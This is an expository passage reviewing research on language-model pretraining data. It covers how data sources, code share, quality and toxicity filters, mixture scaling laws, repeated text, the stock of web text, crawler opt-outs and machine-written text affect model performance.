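Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, filtering or subject, then fine-tuned all the models in the same way before testing them.

To study the effect of subject matter, researchers sorted the Pile into nine sources and trained models with one source left out at a time. The table gives the percentage change in each model's score on 27 sets of questions, relative to a model trained on the whole Pile.

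| Source left out | Share of the Pile | Change on all questions | Change on questions about the same kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | −4.8 | −6.2 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | +1.0 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4 | −4.1 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 | |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | |
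| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| Social | 1% | +0.4 | |

Biomedical papers helped with biomedical questions. But leaving out academic papers did not lower scores on academic questions, while leaving out Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suspect that web pages and books cover so many topics that they already contain much of the academic material. Common Crawl is also the largest source, so part of its effect may come from its size. Relative to their size, books mattered about twice as much as Common Crawl.

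The small changes in score are probably noise. Social text makes up only 1% of the Pile, yet leaving it out lowered the score on web questions by 3.7% and raised the score on another group by 3.5%. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about the same size several times on the same text with different random seeds. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was up to two points of accuracy on most tasks.

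### Code and mathematics

Code and mathematics made no difference in the Pile experiment, but none of the questions required programming. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared 92 public models on a wider range of tasks. The models were released between 2019 and 2024 and had 11 million to 110 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's documented design choices, including the share of its training text that was code, web pages, books or academic writing. For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained one set of decision trees to predict a model's score from only its size and number of training tokens, and another set that also used the other features.

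The added features lowered the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28% in relative terms. The error fell from 8.1 to 6.9 points on the programming test HumanEval and from 4.0 to 3.5 on MMLU with five worked examples. The largest gain was on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Most of the influential features concerned the data or the model's scale, while choices such as the type of normalization layer had small effects.

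Models whose training data was more than 20% to 25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on language tasks such as HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. A share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance the two. This is only a correlation, because models trained on a lot of code may also differ in other ways from models built for conversation.

Liu and colleagues therefore ran a small controlled test, training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of the Dolma corpus and measuring their losses on the tasks. The results mostly agreed with the pattern in the public models. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15% to 25% was best for language and code together. They stopped each run at 10 billion tokens, a tenth of its planned length, so the best share of code could be different in a fully trained model. They then tested an apparent link between web text and lower scores on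 TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy fell with more web text, as expected, but the loss was slightly lower with 50% web text than with 30%.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, made the rate of improvement itself depend on the source. In their law, the part of the loss that comes from limited text is

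B · D^(−β) · Π (u_k·D)^(−γ_k·u_k)

Here u_k is the share of the text from source k, and β and γ_k are fitted separately for each benchmark. Collecting the powers of D shows that the loss term shrinks with an exponent of β + Σ u_k·γ_k. A source therefore makes every additional token more useful if its γ_k is positive and less useful if its γ_k is negative.

The law was fitted to 52 public models. On HumanEval, γ was 0.47 for code and 1.34 for mathematics, so a mixture with 10% code would gain 0.047 in the exponent and one with 10% mathematics would gain 0.134. For books and encyclopedias, γ was negative on programming tests. The law with γ explained 92% of the variation between models on HumanEval, compared with 41% for a law that counts all tokens equally.

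The public mixtures vary in only a few ways, so the fit can't reliably separate sources that tend to rise and fall together, and it doesn't show that mathematical text improves programming three times as much as code does. Hamidieh and colleagues describe the values as associations. The evidence for code is better, because 30 of the 52 models come from DataDecide, which includes versions of one corpus with and without code. The fitted exponent on HumanEval was 0.45 with the full corpus and 0.18 without code, so ten times as much text would remove about 65% of the text-limited loss with code and 34% without it. The researchers also trained new models on the mixtures that their law predicted to be best and worst, and the predicted ranking was correct on several benchmarks.

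### Text in other languages

Translation is a good test of how well the training text matches the task, because the languages in a corpus are easy to count. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on English, German, French or Romanian web text, or on mixtures of two languages. They then fine-tuned the models to translate from English into one of the other three languages.

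They measured quality mainly with BLEU, which counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a translation also appear in a human one. When the pretraining text suited the task, the score followed

f(D_p) = (log(A · D_p^α))^β

D_p is the number of pretraining tokens, and A, α and β are fitted constants. Since log(A·D_p^α) equals log A + α·log D_p, a β of 1 would mean that every tenfold increase in pretraining text adds the same amount to the score. The constants depend on the pretraining languages and the size of the fine-tuning set. The formula also fitted scores on SuperGLUE, a set of English reading and reasoning tests.

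Isik and colleagues also defined a score for how well a corpus matches a translation task:

alignment = P_s·P_t + 0.7·P_s + 0.8·P_t

A corpus's score for a translation task is P_s × P_t + 0.7 P_s + 0.8 P_t, where P_s and P_t are the shares of the corpus in the source and target languages. For translation from English to French, a corpus that is half English and half French scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1. An all-English corpus scores 0.7, an all-French corpus 0.8 and an all-German corpus 0.

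When the fine-tuning set was small, the French BLEU score of models pretrained only on English, German or Romanian rose at first, but began to fluctuate or fall with enough pretraining text. The loss on the translations kept falling smoothly, so the extra text would have seemed helpful to anyone who tracked only that loss. Models pretrained only on French did almost as well as those pretrained on both languages, perhaps because they had to write in French.

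The alignment score doesn't predict when the formula will fail. The formula failed for French after English-only pretraining, which has an alignment score of 0.7, but held for German after pretraining on French or Romanian alone, which scores 0. To find out whether it holds, a developer would have to fine-tune several checkpoints and check whether the translation scores keep rising, as Isik and colleagues recommend.

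Pretraining also mattered less when there was more fine-tuning data. With 42 million tokens of English-French translations, more pretraining text clearly raised the BLEU score. With all 21 billion tokens, more pretraining text barely changed the score, and pretrained models did little or no better than a model trained from scratch on the translations. Most tasks have far less fine-tuning data than that, so pretraining is usually still worthwhile.

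### The age of the text

Longpre and colleagues rebuilt C4 from web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model on each version. They tested the models on five tasks involving news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, with examples sorted by year.

Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average. Each year between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered it by more, about 2.8 points, but fine-tuning on text from the same year as the test did not remove the effect of old pretraining text. Scores fell faster when the test was newer than the pretraining text, though a model trained on 2022 text also did worse on older tests than models trained on text from the time of those tests. Pretraining age had almost no effect on models with 20 million parameters, so experiments with small models could miss it.

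When a forecaster fits a trend to models released over several years, a recently written test can make the older models look weaker than they were, so some of the apparent gain from compute would come from more recent training text.

### How a quality filter works

Most of the web is unsuitable for training, and developers remove much of it with a classifier. They train a small model to distinguish examples of text they want from ordinary web pages, use it to score every page, and discard pages that score below a chosen threshold. For GPT-3, the examples of wanted text were Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. For LLaMA, they were pages that Wikipedia cites.

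To build FineWeb-Edu, its developers had a language model grade a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades, and kept pages that scored at least 3.

Longpre and colleagues tested the classifier that Google used for its PaLM model. The table shows the percentage change in score on question-answering tasks, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

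| Text kept | All questions | Biomedical | Academic | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +2.5 | +6.1 | +6.4 | −2.2 |
| Best 73% | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| Best 46% | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −6.7 |
| 73%, with the best pages removed | −3.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +2.1 |

Removing the 9% of pages that the classifier scored lowest helped the most, and removing more than half of the text still helped slightly. Performance improved most on academic and biomedical questions and fell on book questions, although the classifier gives academic and biomedical writing low scores and books high ones. Its quality scores are therefore a poor guide to which tasks will benefit from filtering.

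Later filters discard far more. The 25 corpora in DataDecide include versions of a large web corpus called DCLM that keep only the top 20%, 10% or 3% of pages. Filtering for educational text probably explains part of the large MMLU advantage that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for FineWeb-Edu over C4 at fixed compute. The two corpora also differ in age and in other cleaning steps, so we can't attribute the whole advantage to the filter.

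### Filtering for toxic text

Longpre and colleagues also scored pages with Perspective, a tool trained on online comments to recognise insults, threats and obscenity. Removing the pages it rated most toxic made the models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it. Removing 39% of C4 this way lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity by 2.7% on average. The loss of text alone probably doesn't explain this drop, since the quality filter removed more text and scores still rose slightly.

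Removing the 8% of pages rated least toxic raised the average by 1.7%, and the models trained on the remaining text were the best at recognising toxicity. One reason may be that books are well written but contain a lot of strong language, so a toxicity filter discards some good prose. Quality filtering made models better at answering questions but also more likely to write toxic text.

### Choosing a corpus with small models

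Since the effect of a source depends on the task, a developer usually has to test candidate corpora. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often tests that use little compute identify the best corpus. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. They used 100 training tokens per parameter at each size, though many of the repeat runs stopped early.

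The researchers compared all 300 pairs of the 25 corpora, checking whether the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better model at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tasks. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the compute needed for the larger one.

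Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of a forecast based on a scaling law fitted to several model sizes. None picked the better corpus more often than ranking models of one size with the same compute. A ranking at one size can't detect a corpus that starts behind and later overtakes another. The researchers saw curves cross, but random variation made true crossings hard to identify.

Small models could rank the corpora on ARC-Easy with a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute, but HellaSwag needed much more, and BoolQ was unpredictable until the large models were partly trained. Small models solve almost no problems on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, so their accuracy can't be used to compare the corpora. When the researchers instead ranked the small models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, they ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly on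 these tests too. The same change didn't help with two mathematics tests.

These results are for models of up to 1 billion parameters. They show that a developer can often rank corpora with little compute, but can't tell from a correct ranking how large the gain will be.

### Adding quality to the loss law

*Scaling Laws Revisited* adds to the usual loss formula a quality variable Q, which is 1 for perfectly clean text and falls towards 0 as the text gets worse:

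L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

This formula is the usual one with D replaced by D·Q^(γ/β), so poor text has the same effect as less text. Suppose that corrupting a tenth of the tokens makes a corpus equivalent to 80% as much clean text. In the corrected Chinchilla law, the model with 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens has a text penalty of 0.076. The corruption would raise this penalty by 8.5%, adding about 0.006 to the total loss.

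The formula was tested by adding seven levels of artificial noise to translation data and to C4. Random noise is only one kind of poor quality, and it harms every task roughly equally. A single value of Q can't describe a filter that improves results on biomedical questions but worsens them on questions about books.

### Adding the mixture to the loss law

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, instead gave every source its own constants:

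L = E + 1/(Σ C_i·h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

h_i is the share of source i in the training text, C_i measures how useful that source is for the text on which the loss is measured, and γ_i sets how quickly its benefit levels off. Each target text needs its own fit. A developer can then search for the shares that give the lowest predicted loss.

As an example with invented constants, suppose there are two sources, prose and code. For each kind of target text, the matching source has C = 4, the other has C = 1, and γ is 0.5 throughout. The developer cares about prose nine times as much as about code, so the last column is 90% of the prose penalty plus 10% of the code penalty.

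| Share of code in training | Mixture penalty on code | Mixture penalty on prose | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.325 |
| 4% | 0.562 | 0.243 | 0.275 |
| 10% | 0.452 | 0.243 | 0.264 |
| 20% | 0.373 | 0.248 | 0.261 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.283 |

Raising the share of code in the training data from 0 to 4% removes almost half of the penalty on code and slightly lowers the penalty on prose. The best share is about 19%, nearly twice the weight the developer gives code. Shukor and colleagues also found in their fits that the best training mixture almost always differed from the mixture on which they wanted a low loss.

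They fitted the law to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on many mixtures of the seven sources in SlimPajama. It predicted the loss of models with 3 billion parameters to within 0.3% on C4, but was off by 4.5% on Wikipedia. About ten mixtures were enough for a good fit with four sources, and about 20 with six or eight.

As a practical test, they looked for the mixture of training data that would give the lowest loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset normally used in post-training. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each, one using this mixture and the other using the usual SlimPajama mixture.

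| Source | Usual mixture | Predicted best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 52.2% | 36.9% |
| C4 | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 3.3% | 13.5% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| GitHub (code) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Books | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Wikipedia | 3.8% | 1.0% |

MMLU accuracy rose from 25%, which is chance level, to 37%. BoolQ rose from 51% to 67%, HellaSwag rose by one point, and ARC-Challenge fell from 43% to 40%. A third model, trained on equal shares of all sources, scored 30% on MMLU and 46% on BoolQ. The models were the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, so the differences in scores come from the mixture, apart from random variation between runs.

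The law gave Wikipedia a share of zero, and the researchers raised it to 1%. This fits the Pile experiment, where leaving out Wikipedia made little difference. The small share for books fits less well, since leaving them out of the Pile did more harm than leaving out any other source except Common Crawl. The two studies used different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other.

### Whether the best mixture depends on model size

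The law above has a separate term for the mixture, so it predicts that the best mixture is the same for models of any size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) found evidence against this in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. They trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. On mathematics, going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss 2.4 times as much as going from the small one to the medium one. On general knowledge, the ratio was 4.3. If every model divided its parameters between the two subjects in the same proportions, the ratios should have been similar.

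Their law therefore lets size and mixture interact:

L = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^α_i · M^β_i)

M is the model's size, and s_i is subject i's share of the training text. If one subject has a larger β_i than another, its part of the loss shrinks faster as models grow, so the best mixture changes with model size. Li and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve to convert losses on many validation sets into benchmark accuracy.

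One scaling law, fitted to mixture-of-experts models of up to 7 billion parameters, was used to choose the training data mixture for a model with 55 billion. Such models use only some of their parameters for each token, about 150 million in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.2 billion in the larger one. Compared with earlier methods, this approach halved the compute used to find a data mixture and raised benchmark scores by up to 3%.

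Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why sources interact. They assume that all subjects share basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also has many rare skills of its own. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, and it learns the ones that reduce its training loss most. Adding code to the mixture therefore leaves less room for rare skills in other subjects, such as medicine.

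The best training mixture gives harder subjects a larger share than they have in the mixture the developer wants the model to do well on. A model needs to see each skill many times to learn it accurately, and harder subjects need more examples. If the model's limited capacity were the only factor, the two mixtures would be the same.

Dai and Zheng tested the theory on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. It predicted the loss on new mixtures with an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the law of Shukor and colleagues, and used 85 fitted constants instead of 595. They judged the resulting mixtures by loss or perplexity, so it isn't clear whether the better predictions lead to better task scores. Shukor and colleagues also tried a law in which size and mixture interact. For models trained on both images and text, its mixtures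 were about as good as the simpler law's, so the interaction may matter little in some settings.

Shukor's law also assumes that a developer can get as much text as needed from every source, which is unrealistic for small, specialised sources. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers the case where the model has to see scarce text repeatedly. In that case, a law that treats all tokens as interchangeable failed completely to describe the loss.

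## Repeated text and text written by models

The usual scaling laws assume that developers can always find more text. The best amount of training text roughly triples when compute increases tenfold. Extending the corrected Chinchilla law to 6 × 10²⁸ operations gives about 370 trillion tokens, which is probably more usable public text than people have ever written. Anyone forecasting a run of that size therefore has to explain where the text will come from. Developers can train on the same text several times or on text written by language models.

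### How much human text there is

The best-known estimates of the stock of public text come from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) published theirs in *Will we run out of data?* and have since revised the numbers. They used Google's index to measure the searchable web and estimated that it contains about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so the total is around 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median estimate to 510 trillion.

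| Source | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Searchable web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much of this text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) judged that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting the model much. They also assumed that training on the same text repeatedly can make it count up to five times. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

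Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the largest training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The whole stock is 20 times the size of Llama 3's training set, so at that rate a training set would reach it in about 3.4 years. The full forecast, which also allows for limits on compute, gives 2028 as the median year in which a single run would use the whole stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. If models are over-trained, with five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the year becomes 2027.

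The 2022 version of the paper had forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted about 10 trillion tokens of such text, assuming an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, and that developers could train on the same text more than once without much harm. These findings delayed the forecast date by four years, without any change in the amount of text on the web.

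More recently, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put the stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and found it plausible that developers would exhaust it before 2027. It still expects enough data for compute to keep growing until 2030, because developers can add images, video, audio and machine-written data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* includes other media and repeated passes, and estimates 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Much of this fifty-fold range depends on whether video teaches a language model anything useful for the tasks being forecast.

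A developer who runs out of text can still lower the loss by building a larger model. In the corrected Chinchilla law, when a compute-optimal model is trained on 300 trillion tokens, its limited size and limited text each add about 0.011 to the loss. Enlarging the model without limit would remove only the part due to size. This would lower the loss as much as multiplying the compute by about 55 would if text were unlimited. Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimate that larger models can substitute for up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress flattens. Both results extrapolate Hoffmann's formula far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

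Other languages have much less text than English. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3% of global web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the 1.3% share holds for the searchable web, Chinese has under 7 trillion tokens before filtering, less than half of Llama 3's training set.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

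Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file can't block them. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked about 14,000 sites whose text appears in three training corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's tokens as restricted if the site asked the crawler of at least one AI company or web archive to stay off the whole site.

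The restricted share of tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. These figures overstate what any one developer loses, because they count a site as restricted even if it bars only OpenAI. The largest sources in C4 barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their tokens, but Google's AI crawler from only 9.8%. Terms of service also restricted 45% of C4, though most crawlers ignore them.

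Sites have continued to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites and 25% of the top thousand barred GPTBot, the crawler that collects OpenAI's training text. Ordinary sites opt out much less often. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% opted out of AI training. In the Czech Republic, default settings of web platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs, so one company's decision can opt thousands of sites out at once. Lawenda also found that site lists taken from Common Crawl missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler don't appear on them.

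Restrictions on crawling change the mix of text as well as the amount. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting barred GPTBot, compared with 4% of those rated low. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose. A scaling law fitted to a 2020 crawl therefore describes slightly different text from what developers can collect now.

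So far, opt-outs seem to have had little effect on models' abilities. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without text from sites that had opted out. As of January 2025, the gap in general knowledge was close to zero, but excluding major publishers lowered performance in specialised areas such as biomedical research. This matches the earlier finding that many web pages cover the same general subjects, while biomedical papers are harder to replace. The educational quality of web text hasn't fallen either. By August 2025, sites had barred Common Crawl from the pages that supplied over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024, yet the share of FineWeb text that passes the educational filter rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

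### What a second pass is worth

An epoch is one pass through the training text. Most large language models before 2023 trained for a single epoch, and it wasn't clear how much a model gained from seeing the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters on parts of C4, varying the amount of unique text and the number of epochs.

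They kept Hoffmann's formula but replaced the number of tokens D with an effective number D′. If a developer has U unique tokens and makes P passes, then

D′ = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−(P−1)/R*))]

R*, which the fit put at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses value. With one pass, D′ equals U. The second pass is worth 97% of the same amount of fresh text, the fourth 85% and the sixteenth 38%. However many passes the developer makes, D′ stays below about 16U.

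The compute-optimal training set for the 74-billion-parameter model in the first section is 1.36 trillion tokens. Suppose the developer has only a quarter of that, or 0.34 trillion. The table is only an illustration because it combines R* = 15 with the corrected Chinchilla constants, which come from a different set of experiments. The last column shows the penalty if every token had been fresh.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Text penalty | Text penalty with fresh text |
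|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.68 trillion | 0.67 trillion | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 1.36 trillion | 1.26 trillion | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 2.72 trillion | 2.24 trillion | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 5.44 trillion | 3.56 trillion | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| No limit | | 5.44 trillion | 0.046 | 0 |

Four passes make up for nearly all of the missing text, leaving the loss only 0.002 higher than it would be with 1.36 trillion fresh tokens. The table leaves out the full law's discount on parameters when a model is large for its text. In the largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. Scores on downstream tasks didn't differ noticeably for up to four passes, so light repetition shouldn't make forecasts of scores from loss less accurate.

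Heavy repetition gave worse results than the formula predicts. In some runs, such as those with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training because the model was memorising its text, which the formula doesn't account for. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried making up for the shortage of text with Python code instead of repetition. Adding code helped about as much as doubling the available text, even on tasks that involved only ordinary language.

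### Newer measurements of repetition

The law of Muennighoff and colleagues gives repeated text the same value whatever the size of the model or the amount of text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested this on models with 23 to 361 million parameters, trained on web pages for up to 16 passes. For each model size they first measured the loss after one pass over different amounts of fresh text. They could then look up how much fresh text, U_eq, would have given the same loss as a repeated run, and calculate the average value of a repeated token:

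η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Suppose a model is trained on 1 billion tokens four times and ends with the loss that 3.1 billion fresh tokens would have given. The 3 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 2.1 billion fresh ones would have, so η is 0.7.

A second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of fresh text at every training budget, in line with the older law. Later passes lost value faster than it predicts. The number of passes at which η falls to one half followed

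P_half ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

This is about five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten or eleven at 300. In the older law, η reaches one half only after about 25 passes. The new measurements come from much smaller models than the 8.7-billion-parameter one that did well with four passes, so the correct figure for large models may lie between the old and new estimates.

These results lead to different forecasts of the data stock. If five passes count as three times the text rather than five, the effective stock is 40% smaller, and at the historical growth rate developers would use it up about seven months earlier.

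Chai and Xiong also found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh text at the same compute, depends on a single quantity:

ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07, with z = (P − 1) · N/U

Here ΔL is in bits per byte and N counts all of the model's parameters. Each repeat hurts a larger model more, unless the model also has more unique text. When every model had the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes hardly changed. Earlier studies had seemed to disagree about whether large models tolerate repetition because they held different things fixed.

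A law that treats repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text can't describe a model that ends up worse than it would have been after one pass. This happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison. Adding a penalty based on z cut the typical error of the fit from 13% to 3%.

A fixed body of text therefore limits how much compute is useful. For 0.5 billion tokens, the lowest predicted loss was for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes, and using more compute in any way raised the predicted loss. The calculation with 300 trillion tokens, which enlarges the model indefinitely, assumes that this rise doesn't happen. Replaying the same portion of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the run, also raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

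Better training methods can get more out of scarce text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training objective, in which the model predicts the next token after a random part of its input has been hidden. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. They also proposed a scaling law in which model size and the amount of text interact. It fitted results from training on repeated text substantially better than Hoffmann's law, which has a separate term for each.

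### Why rare material disappears

Machine-written text is much easier to get than human text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing eight hours a day would need about six months to match that yearly output, and that employing them for a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The main objection to training on model output is the risk of a process called model collapse.

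A model trained on text that people wrote generates a new corpus, and a second model trains only on that corpus. The second model then generates the corpus for a third, and so on. Each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output, so anything that happens to be missing from the sample is lost to every later generation.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents and one of them is about a rare disease. Even if the first model learned the frequency of every subject perfectly, there would be a 37% chance, or (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, that a sample of 10,000 documents from it contained nothing about the disease. If each later model is trained on such a sample from the one before, the chance that the subject has disappeared rises to 53% by the second generation and 73% by the fifth. A subject that fills a tenth of the corpus is quite safe, because its share typically changes by only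 about 3% of its value per generation. Real models also learn frequencies imperfectly, especially for things that appear only once or twice in their training data, and each generation passes its errors on to the next.

Shumailov and colleagues, who brought the idea to wide attention, found this pattern in experiments. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), their 2024 paper found that training indiscriminately on model output irreversibly erased rare events from the original data and narrowed what the models produced.

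### Collapse as a change in the scaling law

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, describe the same process as a change in the curve that relates error to data. In their theory, the error of a model trained on T samples of human data shrinks as T^(−c), where c is a positive constant. If n generations of models come in between, each trained on T₀ samples, the error on real data becomes

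E_n ≈ T^(−c) + n · T₀^(−c)

The first term still shrinks as the last model is trained on more text. The second doesn't depend on T, so it acts as a new floor, which rises with each generation.

If c = 0.5 and every model trains on a million samples, a model trained on human data has an error of 0.001. The error rises to 0.002 with one generation of models between the human data and the final model, and to 0.006 with five. But if each earlier model had trained on 100 million samples, the five generations would add only 0.0005, bringing the error to 0.0015. In this theory, collapse happens when n, the number of generations in between, is much larger than (T₀/T)^c, which is 10 in this last example. A developer who uses a strong, well-trained model to write text for a smaller one therefore runs little risk of collapse, whereas models of equal size that train on each other's output soon get worse.

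Both accounts assume that machine text replaces human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that collapse doesn't occur if each generation's output is added to the human text and earlier output. In the rare disease example, the original document stays in every training set, so the disease can become a smaller part of the text but can't disappear by chance.

Developers who keep their old crawls are in the situation that Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe, because they still have the human text of earlier years. The risk is greater for subjects on which people have written only recently, because there is no older human text to keep and new crawls contain an unknown amount of model output. *Context Collapse* lists possible defences, such as detecting and filtering out machine text, or using a program to accept or reject each generated passage. Gerstgrasser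 and colleagues' finding also concerns only whether models get worse, so it doesn't show that adding machine text makes them better.

### Rewritten web pages and generated textbooks

Developers who use machine text on purpose control what the model writes. In rewriting, a language model turns a real web page into clearer prose or questions and answers, so the facts still come from a person. In textbook-style generation, the model gets only a topic or outline and writes the lesson itself. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known.

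*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote the machine text, either by rewriting Common Crawl pages or by writing textbook chapters on topics taken from them. The researchers measured every model's loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of English text from the Pile.

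| Machine-written text | Result when used alone | Best share when mixed with web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedic prose | No better than web pages | About 30% at all scales |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better than web pages | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| Generated textbooks | Clearly worse than web pages | Under 5% in small runs, larger in big ones, but generally below the shares for rewritten pages |

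The 30% figure for the best share is approximate, because the search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, and the main experiments used thirds.

Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss with five to ten times less training at large data budgets. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, five to ten times as much text would lower the loss of the 74-billion-parameter model by 0.034 to 0.043, which is not much less than the 0.053 reduction from ten times the compute. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a large developer, because the web pages in the experiment were unfiltered. Rewriting them into clean prose has some of the same effect as a quality filter, which most developers already use.

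Kang and colleagues also fitted Hoffmann's formula to each mixture. It predicted the loss of the longest runs to within about 0.4%, and it gave almost every mixture with machine text a lower loss floor than web pages alone. The mixture with one third rewritten prose had the lowest floor. This is the opposite of what collapse theory predicts, and later theoretical work by Dohmatob and colleagues had suggested that even 1% machine text could do harm. However, Kang and colleagues studied only one generation of machine text, and floors are the least reliable part of any fitted law. Their generated textbooks did behave somewhat as the theory predicts, giving a higher loss on most kinds of text when training sets were small.

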